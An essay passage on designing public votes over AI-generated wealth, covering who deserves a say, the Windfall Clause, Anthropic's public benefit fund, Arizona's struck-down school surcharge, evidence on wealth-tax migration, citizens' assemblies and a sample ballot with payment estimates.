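Foreign shareholders have the clearest grievance. Norway's oil fund owns shares in Nvidia, so Sanders's bill would halve Norwegians' indirect stake in the company, and no Norwegian could vote on it. A call-center worker in Manila may lose her job to an American AI system, but she would lose it whoever owned shares in the AI company. The vote affects foreign workers like her mainly by deciding whether they could receive any of the money.

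People who produced training data have a claim on the money, and it isn't obvious that this claim depends on which country they live in. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign for an AI dividend with more than 1,000 signers, states that AI "was trained on the labor of all". If that is why the public deserves a share, an American who posted a few photographs doesn't deserve more than a Brazilian who wrote hundreds of encyclopedia articles. A dividend for Americans alone needs another justification, such as the research that American taxpayers funded.

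However, having a claim to some of the money does not by itself give a person a vote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, citing the right to share in the benefits of science in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They treat the right to help govern the technology as a separate matter. *The Right to AI* (2025) goes further and argues that people have a right to take part in decisions about AI, partly because they produce its data.

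For now, foreigners have few ways to press either claim. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that democracy within fixed territories gives affected outsiders no democratic way to protect their interests. Taxation has the same problem. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, the countries with the advanced chips and leading companies can set tax rates on them, while other countries get left behind.

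Christiano thinks outsiders should have some say, for now through negotiations between governments. This approach is realistic, but it works only if the governments represent their people and the stronger ones don't exploit the weaker. Few countries could bargain with the United States on equal terms over AI.

### Resident non-citizens and future people

The case for giving resident non-citizens a vote is much stronger. They pay the same taxes and obey the same laws as their neighbors, and an AI engineer on a work visa could owe tax on her stock with no say in the rate. Switzerland's 2016 proposal would have given a basic income to all residents, but about a quarter of them were foreigners and could not vote on it. Alaska pays its dividend to permanent residents who aren't citizens, though only citizens could vote in 1976 and 1999.

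One objection to letting non-citizens vote is that they can become citizens if they want a vote. That is fair if the process is quick, but some workers in the United States wait more than ten years for permanent residence, the step before citizenship. Another objection is that temporary residents might vote for large payments now and leave others with the consequences. A residence requirement addresses this better than excluding them. New Zealand lets permanent residents vote in national elections after they have lived there for a year.

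Future people can't vote under any rule, though they may have more at stake than anyone alive. A majority that spent AI wealth immediately would leave them with less, while one that invested all of it would deprive poor people today for the sake of descendants who will probably be richer. Voters sometimes provide for the future, as Alaskans did in 1976 when they voted to save oil money.

Children can't vote, though they will live longest with the result. California's billionaire tax failed although most voters under 30 supported it. The demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents should cast extra votes for their children, but parents might use those votes for what they want themselves. A fairer conclusion is that a majority has less right to make decisions that later voters can't undo.

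### The Windfall Clause

Some researchers have tried to share AI wealth worldwide without a vote. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The full report, by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, followed the next year. The amount owed would rise with a company's profits as a share of the world's total economic output:

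| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in that band owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, then 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion:

$24.12 billion + $464 billion = $488.12 billion

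Companies were meant to sign early, while such profits seemed unlikely. If a company had a 1% chance of reaching that level by 2060, the promise would cost it about $649 million in 2010 dollars, only about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that a tax might be better overall. But a government taxes for the benefit of its own citizens, while a windfall clause could send money to other countries. The clause also needs the agreement of "individual firms, not political majorities". *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way.

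The drawback of avoiding majorities, however, is that nobody outside the company would have an equal say over the promise or its terms. The original 2019 paper calls for the money's distributors to have legitimacy, "so that people feel the money is being spent fairly", but legitimacy here means public acceptance. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* warns that the clause could move profits from millions of ordinary shareholders to the control of a chief executive. Whether that happens depends on who controls the money, a question the 2019 paper left for later research.

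No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the caps in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a plan for a fund in which everyone on earth would own a share and the poorest would be paid first. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists windfall clauses among the options economists are still evaluating.

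The lowest band is no longer hypothetical. Nvidia's profit, at the rate of its latest quarter, is about $261 billion a year, and 0.1% of world output is about $120 billion. Under the clause it would owe:

1% × ($261 billion − $120 billion) ≈ $1.4 billion a year

That is about 17 cents for each person in the world. Anthropic, which makes no profit, would owe nothing.

Companies have started to offer shares instead. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its stock into a new public benefit fund if its stockholders approved (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Bailey (2026), in *Anthropic Has Set Aside 5 Percent for the Public*, valued the stake at about $100 billion, based on a company value of $2 trillion. At November's price the stake would be worth about $75 billion, or $9 for each person in the world. The company's founders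 have also pledged to give away 80% of their own wealth (Fortune, 2026).

Unlike the Windfall Clause, the fund doesn't depend on profits, and it could pay people in any country. But Anthropic set it up as a limited liability company, which doesn't have to disclose as much as a charitable foundation or spend a minimum amount each year. Anthropic promised to explain later how the fund would be governed. When the plan was announced, Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that AI companies had not yet settled who would choose the beneficiaries.

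## How a vote on AI wealth could be designed and what it could bind

When AI companies voluntarily offer to share money, they decide who receives it. A public vote could let voters decide instead, but only where they have legal power over the companies or their owners. Courts can also strike down a measure after it passes, and founders can move away before it takes effect.

### Legal limits

According to USAFacts' *Referendum definition*, the United States has no national referendums, so Americans cannot hold a binding national vote on AI wealth. Swissinfo reports that Matsusaka has suggested starting with advisory national votes, which would not require a constitutional amendment. But it is unclear whether any of Congress's listed powers covers holding even an advisory vote, according to Law & Liberty. Congress could also ignore the result, as Iceland's parliament did after the country's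 2012 vote on natural resources.

States can hold binding votes, but a new measure has to fit the state's constitution, including the parts that earlier voters added. Arizona's 3.5% surcharge on high incomes, which 51.7% of voters approved in 2020, failed for this reason. In 1980, Arizonans had voted to add a limit on school districts' spending to the constitution. As an ordinary law, the surcharge could not change that limit, so its sponsors called the money for schools "grants", which the constitution exempts. They kept that label even though the legislature's legal staff warned them before the vote that it was probably invalid.

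In the Arizona Supreme Court's *Karen Fann et al. v. State of Arizona et al* (2021), six of the seven judges reasoned as follows:

1. The constitution lists grants alongside gifts, aid and contributions, and it exempts federal grants separately. In that list, "grants" therefore means voluntary private donations, and money from the surcharge counted toward the spending limit.
2. If the schools were already at the limit, hundreds of millions of dollars would pile up in a state account that nobody could spend or refund.
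3. A court can keep the valid part of an initiative if that part works by itself and voters could sensibly have approved it alone. No informed voter would have approved a tax whose revenue nobody could spend, so the tax could not survive without the spending rule.

The sponsors replied that legislators could lift the limit each year by a two-thirds vote. The judges pointed out that at least five attempts to do so had failed in four years, and that people had voted for the surcharge because legislators wouldn't fund the schools. But the court also held, in the sponsors' favor, that the two-thirds majority legislators need for a new tax doesn't apply to initiatives.

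The Supreme Court left a trial judge, John Hannah, to work out whether a significant amount of money would be stuck. In Maricopa County Superior Court's *Karen Fann, et al. v. State of Arizona, et al* (2022), he started from the sponsors' own estimate of $289 million for 2023. He took off the 12% that might count as real grants, then the 20.2% of the rest that would go to charter schools, which the limit doesn't cover:

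$289 million × 0.88 × 0.798 ≈ $203 million

Hannah struck down the whole measure but objected that the higher court's reasoning gave legislators "a decisive advantage over the electorate". Legislators can pass a tax for schools and deal with the spending limit later, while voters have to get everything right the first time.

Arizona's legislature may not repeal a law that voters passed, but it had changed other tax laws in ways that greatly reduced what the surcharge would raise. The surcharge's $289 million was about a third of the $827 million that voters had read about in 2020. A measure on AI wealth would face the same risk, because legislators could leave the tax in place and exempt most of what it covers.

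Sponsors can avoid some of these problems. If a spending limit or a ban on asset taxes, such as California's Proposition 42, would block the measure, they can write it as a constitutional amendment. They can also state where the money goes if a court rejects the spending rule, which might have saved Arizona's tax.

### How much wealth would leave

Opponents of wealth taxes usually warn that rich people will move. Switzerland is a good place to test this because its cantons set their own wealth tax rates. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) found that when a canton cut its rate by one percentage point, the wealth its residents reported rose by at least 43% after six years.

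They then examined where such increases come from by comparing Lucerne, which halved its rate in 2009, with neighboring Bern, which cut its rate by about 14%. By 2015 reported wealth had grown 33.7 percentage points more in Lucerne:

| Source of the extra wealth in Lucerne | Percentage points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers moving in | 8.1 | 24% |
| Housing and other non-financial assets | 7.0 | 21% |
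| Financial assets of people who already lived there | 18.6 | 55% |

Extra saving explains only a small part of the increase in financial assets. Swiss banks don't report account balances to the tax authorities, so the most likely explanation is that residents declared money they had previously hidden. The Lucerne cantonal government had argued in *Änderung des Steuergesetzes (Teilrevision 2008)* (2007), the official booklet for the vote on the cut, that lower rates would help to stop tax flight. Brülhart and colleagues concluded that the government had overestimated how readily people move. The cut didn't pay for itself, since half the rate on a third more wealth raises only about two-thirds as much.

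Moves abroad are rarer. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) used Swedish and Danish tax records and found that a one-percentage-point rise in the top wealth tax rate reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run. When a wealthy business owner left Sweden, employment in their firms fell by 33%, but other Swedish firms absorbed 45% of the firms that closed. For each extra dollar that a wealth tax would raise if nobody reacted, the government loses 22 cents to migration and 54 cents to changes in saving, avoidance and evasion. If the two losses add up, it keeps about 24 cents. These other responses are therefore a much better argument against a wealth tax than migration.

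Americans move between states more easily than Swedes move abroad, but taxes still explain few of their moves. Young (2026), in *Millionaire Migration and the Taxation of Top Incomes*, reported that 2.4% of people with million-dollar incomes change states each year. Of those who move, 47% go to a state with lower taxes and 32% to one with higher taxes. The difference gives a rough estimate of moves for tax reasons:

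(47% − 32%) × 2.4% ≈ 0.36% of millionaires a year

After New Jersey raised its top rate in 2004, Young estimated that one millionaire in 2,000 left because of the tax. Tax Policy Center's *Do High State Taxes Drive Away Millionaires?* describes an earlier study by Young, Charles Varner and two Treasury economists, in which tax rates had no apparent effect on migration once the researchers excluded moves to Florida.

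These averages are a poor guide to AI fortunes, which belong to very few people. A state with 9,000 millionaires is barely affected if 30 of them leave, but one departing founder can take billions of dollars out of a wealth tax. Equitable Growth's *Taxing the rich* also describes a minority of millionaires who move often. They are relatively young, unmarried and childless, and they live on capital rather than work. Some early AI shareholders probably fit that description better than the typical surgeon or business owner.

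A tax that takes shares from the company avoids most of this problem, because a founder who moves to Florida or Singapore still owns part of the same diluted company. The company could try to leave, but since 2004 US tax law has generally treated a company that reincorporates abroad as American if its old shareholders still own at least 80% of it. No vote can prevent new AI companies from starting abroad instead.

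A ballot measure should set a percentage of a company's shares, not an amount of money, because share prices change faster than anyone can organize a vote. Anthropic's value rose from $965 billion in May 2026 to about $1.5 trillion in November, while a Swiss initiative allows 18 months just to collect signatures. A measure that took $48 billion from the company would have taken 5% of it in May but only 3.2% in November. If the price had halved instead, the same sum would have been 10%.

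### Citizens' assemblies before a vote

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen residents who hear evidence, discuss it and recommend a policy. It can help with ballot measures because most voters don't have time to study the details, and a sponsor who controls the text can ask for as much as voters will tolerate. Randomly chosen residents have less reason to ask for that much.

Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 on the constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% of members favored allowing abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee then settled on a 12-week limit for such abortions, and the government published an outline of the law. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved removing the ban. Polls had shown support for some change before the assembly met, so the assembly probably did more to convince politicians that they could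 hold the vote than to convince voters.

Ireland also shows how the method can fail. Another assembly recommended that the constitution oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support people who care for others. The government put weaker wording on the ballot, which said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. In March 2024, 73.9% of voters rejected it. An assembly on AI wealth would need a guarantee that its own text would reach voters.

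In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens spent most of 2004 choosing a new voting system, and 57.7% of voters approved it in 2005. The government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. Support fell to 39% in a second vote four years later.

An assembly shouldn't make the final decision, because a small sample can be wrong by chance. Suppose 55% of the public would support a 20% public stake in AI companies after hearing the evidence. The share of supporters in a random group of 99 typically varies by about 5 points, so roughly one such assembly in six would have a majority against the stake.

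### Choosing among several options

A yes-or-no vote can't show whether people who reject a large public stake would accept a small one, but a Swiss-style ballot with two rival proposals and a tie-break question can. If people vote sincerely, this method picks the option that would beat each of the others one-on-one, whenever there is one. If that option is a proposal, it passes, and the tie-break question selects it if its rival passes too. If it is current law, both proposals fail. The method doesn't help when majority preferences form a cycle, with each option losing to another.

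This kind of vote led to a smaller tax cut in Bern than in Lucerne. Both cantonal parliaments wanted to cut the top wealth tax rate by about half. Lucerne's voters could only accept or reject the cut, and 77% accepted it. In Bern, citizens can put their own version on the ballot, and a committee proposed a smaller cut. According to FDP Bern's *Sessionsbericht Novembersession 2007* (2007), the committee gave its proposal a title that promised relief for families and the middle class and opposed "tax gifts for top earners". Bern's voters approved the idea of a cut with 60% in favor and chose the smaller one by 50.9% to 49.1%. If they could only have accepted or rejected the larger cut, they might well have passed it.

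Voters can also reject every option. In the City of Bern's *Resultate städtische Volksabstimmung vom 1. Juni*, both versions of a proposal failed. The version with new parking permit fees won 42.24%, and the version without them won 43.39%.

A vote with several options and no tie-break can leave it unclear what voters decided. Sweden's 1980 advisory vote on nuclear power offered three options, which received 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7%. All three involved an eventual phase-out, but none won a majority, and Sweden still runs nuclear plants.

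When a vote only has to set a number, each voter could write down the stake they want, and the law could adopt the median answer. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 35 write 0%, 20 write 5%, 15 write 10% and 30 write 25%. The median is 5%. A voter who wants 10% gains nothing by writing 50%, because her answer is above the median either way. This would remove the sponsor's power to choose the number, but no country seems to have tried it in a national vote.

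### Votes in stages and votes that expire

Voting first on the principle and later on the details suits people who like an idea but want to see the terms. In a 1992 referendum, 84.7% of New Zealand's voters voted to change the electoral system, and voters picked a preferred replacement from four options. A year later, that replacement beat the existing system by only 53.9% to 46.1%. Support for sharing AI wealth could shrink in the same way once voters see a rate and a list of companies.

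Scotland put both questions on one ballot in 1997. A Scottish parliament won 74.3% of the vote, and giving it the power to vary income tax won 63.5%. A single ballot is safer than leaving the second question for later, as Switzerland did with its 2024 pension increase. If the votes must be separate, the law should set the date of the second, so that a new government can't simply drop it.

An expiry date lets voters adopt an uncertain reform without committing to it permanently. The Swiss constitution allows the federal government to collect income tax and value-added tax only until a set date. In 2018, 84.1% of voters approved extending that date to 2035. California's higher rates for top earners also began as a temporary tax, which voters extended and later made permanent.

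Expiry dates work less well for AI wealth. If a higher tax on share sales were temporary, founders could wait until it expired to sell. A public stake also needs a rule for what happens to the shares if voters don't renew the fund, and a careless rule would encourage them to break it up. If a vote against renewal meant dividing a $2.8 trillion fund equally among 340 million people, each would get about $8,200 immediately, and a majority might find that hard to refuse.

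### Information and campaign money

Many governments send voters an official booklet, which is useful only if its figures are right. In 2016, 50.8% of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to end a tax disadvantage for married couples. The government had told them that the disadvantage affected about 80,000 two-earner couples. The correct figure was about 454,000, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote in 2019. The figures in a booklet on AI shares would be much less certain, so an independent budget office should write the booklet and give a range of share prices.

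Spending limits are meant to keep one side from drowning out the other. Britain allowed each lead campaign to spend £7 million on the 2016 vote on leaving the European Union, or about 15 pence per registered voter. Opponents of California's billionaire tax raised about $16 per registered voter. But two years after the British vote, the Electoral Commission fined the main Leave campaign £61,000 for breaking spending rules, and the result stood.

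The United States can't copy the British rule because the Supreme Court has protected companies' campaign spending on ballot measures since 1978 and struck down a limit on donations to ballot campaigns in 1981. A state could give both sides an equal public grant, but it probably couldn't raise the grant to match an opponent's spending, since the court rejected that arrangement for candidates in a 2011 Arizona case.

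### Fixed payments and an independent manager

Writing equal payments into the measure avoids majority cycles, but an ordinary law protects those payments only weakly, as Alaska's dividend formula has shown. A rule meant to last should be in the constitution and should set payments as a share of the fund's value, because fixed payments could drain the fund after a crash.

An independent manager keeps politicians from choosing investments to help their friends or their districts. Norway's central bank manages the country's oil fund within limits that the finance ministry sets, and a state corporation manages Alaska's. But an independent manager can't protect the dividend if legislators decide how to use the money once it leaves the fund.

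### Public forums on AI

Several organizations have already consulted groups of ordinary people about AI, mostly about how it should behave. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, worked with Anthropic to ask about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. That year Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should treat their users. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods for setting rules for AI.

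Governments have organized forums too. In 2024 about 450 people in Taiwan discussed online fraud and AI-generated fakes, and the legislature passed a law on fraudulent advertising a few months later. The same year, Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen residents for their views on AI policy.

None of these forums appears to have had the division of AI-generated wealth as its main question. Companies paid for some of them, and companies have little reason to ask the public how much of their stock it should own. The main proposals from 2026 also focus on other subjects. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of AI labs and national governments, on how fast AI development should go. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, wants community assemblies to have a role in international AI governance.

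The forums suggest that people without technical training can discuss AI usefully, but they are weak evidence about a decision on money, because no participant stood to gain or lose a dividend and no company stood to lose its shares.

### One possible ballot

This plan combines the parts that have worked elsewhere. In a country with binding national votes, the result would be law. In the United States, the result would be advisory, and Congress would promise in advance to vote on the winning version within 90 days.

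| Who | What they would decide |
|---|---|
| Legislature, before the vote | Which companies are covered; that the public's shares carry no votes; that payments are equal and do not reduce existing benefits |
| Citizens' assembly | Two sizes for the public stake |
| Voters | Yes or no to each size, with a tie-break question |
| Independent manager | Investments and sales of shares |
| Voters, ten years later | Whether new companies must keep contributing |

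If the shares were non-voting, the fund would collect dividends without gaining control of the companies, so someone who wants only the dividend could vote yes. If voters said no after ten years, the fund would stop taking new shares but keep the ones it had, so nobody would get a cash payout from ending the program.

Suppose the assembly chose 5% and 20%. At the June 2026 prices behind Sanders's figure of $7 trillion for half of the companies, the whole group was worth $14 trillion. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, the voter booklet could print this:

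| | 5% stake | 20% stake |
|---|---|---|
| New shares for every 100 existing ones | 5.3 | 25 |
| Value of the fund | $0.7 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| Yearly payment per person | $82 | $329 |
| Yearly payment if share prices halve | $41 | $165 |
| Loss on $10,000 of AI shares in a pension | $500 | $2,000 |

Someone with $10,000 of AI shares would need about six years of payments to recover the loss under either version. The companies pay small dividends or none, so the manager would have to sell shares to make the payments. The fund would shrink if the remaining shares grew in value by less than 4% a year. Printing such unexciting figures would probably lose votes, but voters who approved the plan after seeing them would have less reason to feel cheated later.

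The best objection is that the plan settles the most important question, how to use the money, before anyone votes. Voters have repeatedly preferred schools, pensions and help for displaced workers to cash for everyone, but under this plan they could choose only the size of a cash payment that many of them may not want. Deciding the use in advance prevents a fight over how to divide the money, but it also gives whoever decides much of the power that the vote was supposed to give the public.

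That objection is strong enough to justify a change. The assembly could also choose between equal payments and one public use, such as unemployment insurance, before the ballot is printed. This would give up some protection against cycles, but a choice between two uses is much narrower than the open-ended bargaining that causes most of them.

### Leaving the decision to a legislature

A legislature would do several things better than this plan. It can amend a bill when someone finds a mistake, compensate small shareholders, and change a rate when share prices collapse. It can also trade a concession on AI shares for one on another issue, which matters to founders, who have far more at stake than other voters. In Britain, Parliament would need only an ordinary law to set up the "National AI Dividend Fund" that the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposes in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

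A later Parliament could close the fund just as easily. A legislature also hears more from companies than from households, because a company that could lose a fifth of its stock will hire lobbyists and a household that would receive $329 a year won't. A public vote forces the companies to persuade millions of people instead of a few committee members, though they still have an advantage, as California showed.

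A legislature that agrees on a plan can act within weeks, while a citizens' assembly and a campaign would take more than a year. But Sanders's bill has little chance in the current Congress, so waiting for legislators may take longer than holding a vote. Congress would still need to act after an advisory vote, but members who support a public stake could cite a specific size, and members who oppose it would have to explain to their own voters why they disagree with the result.
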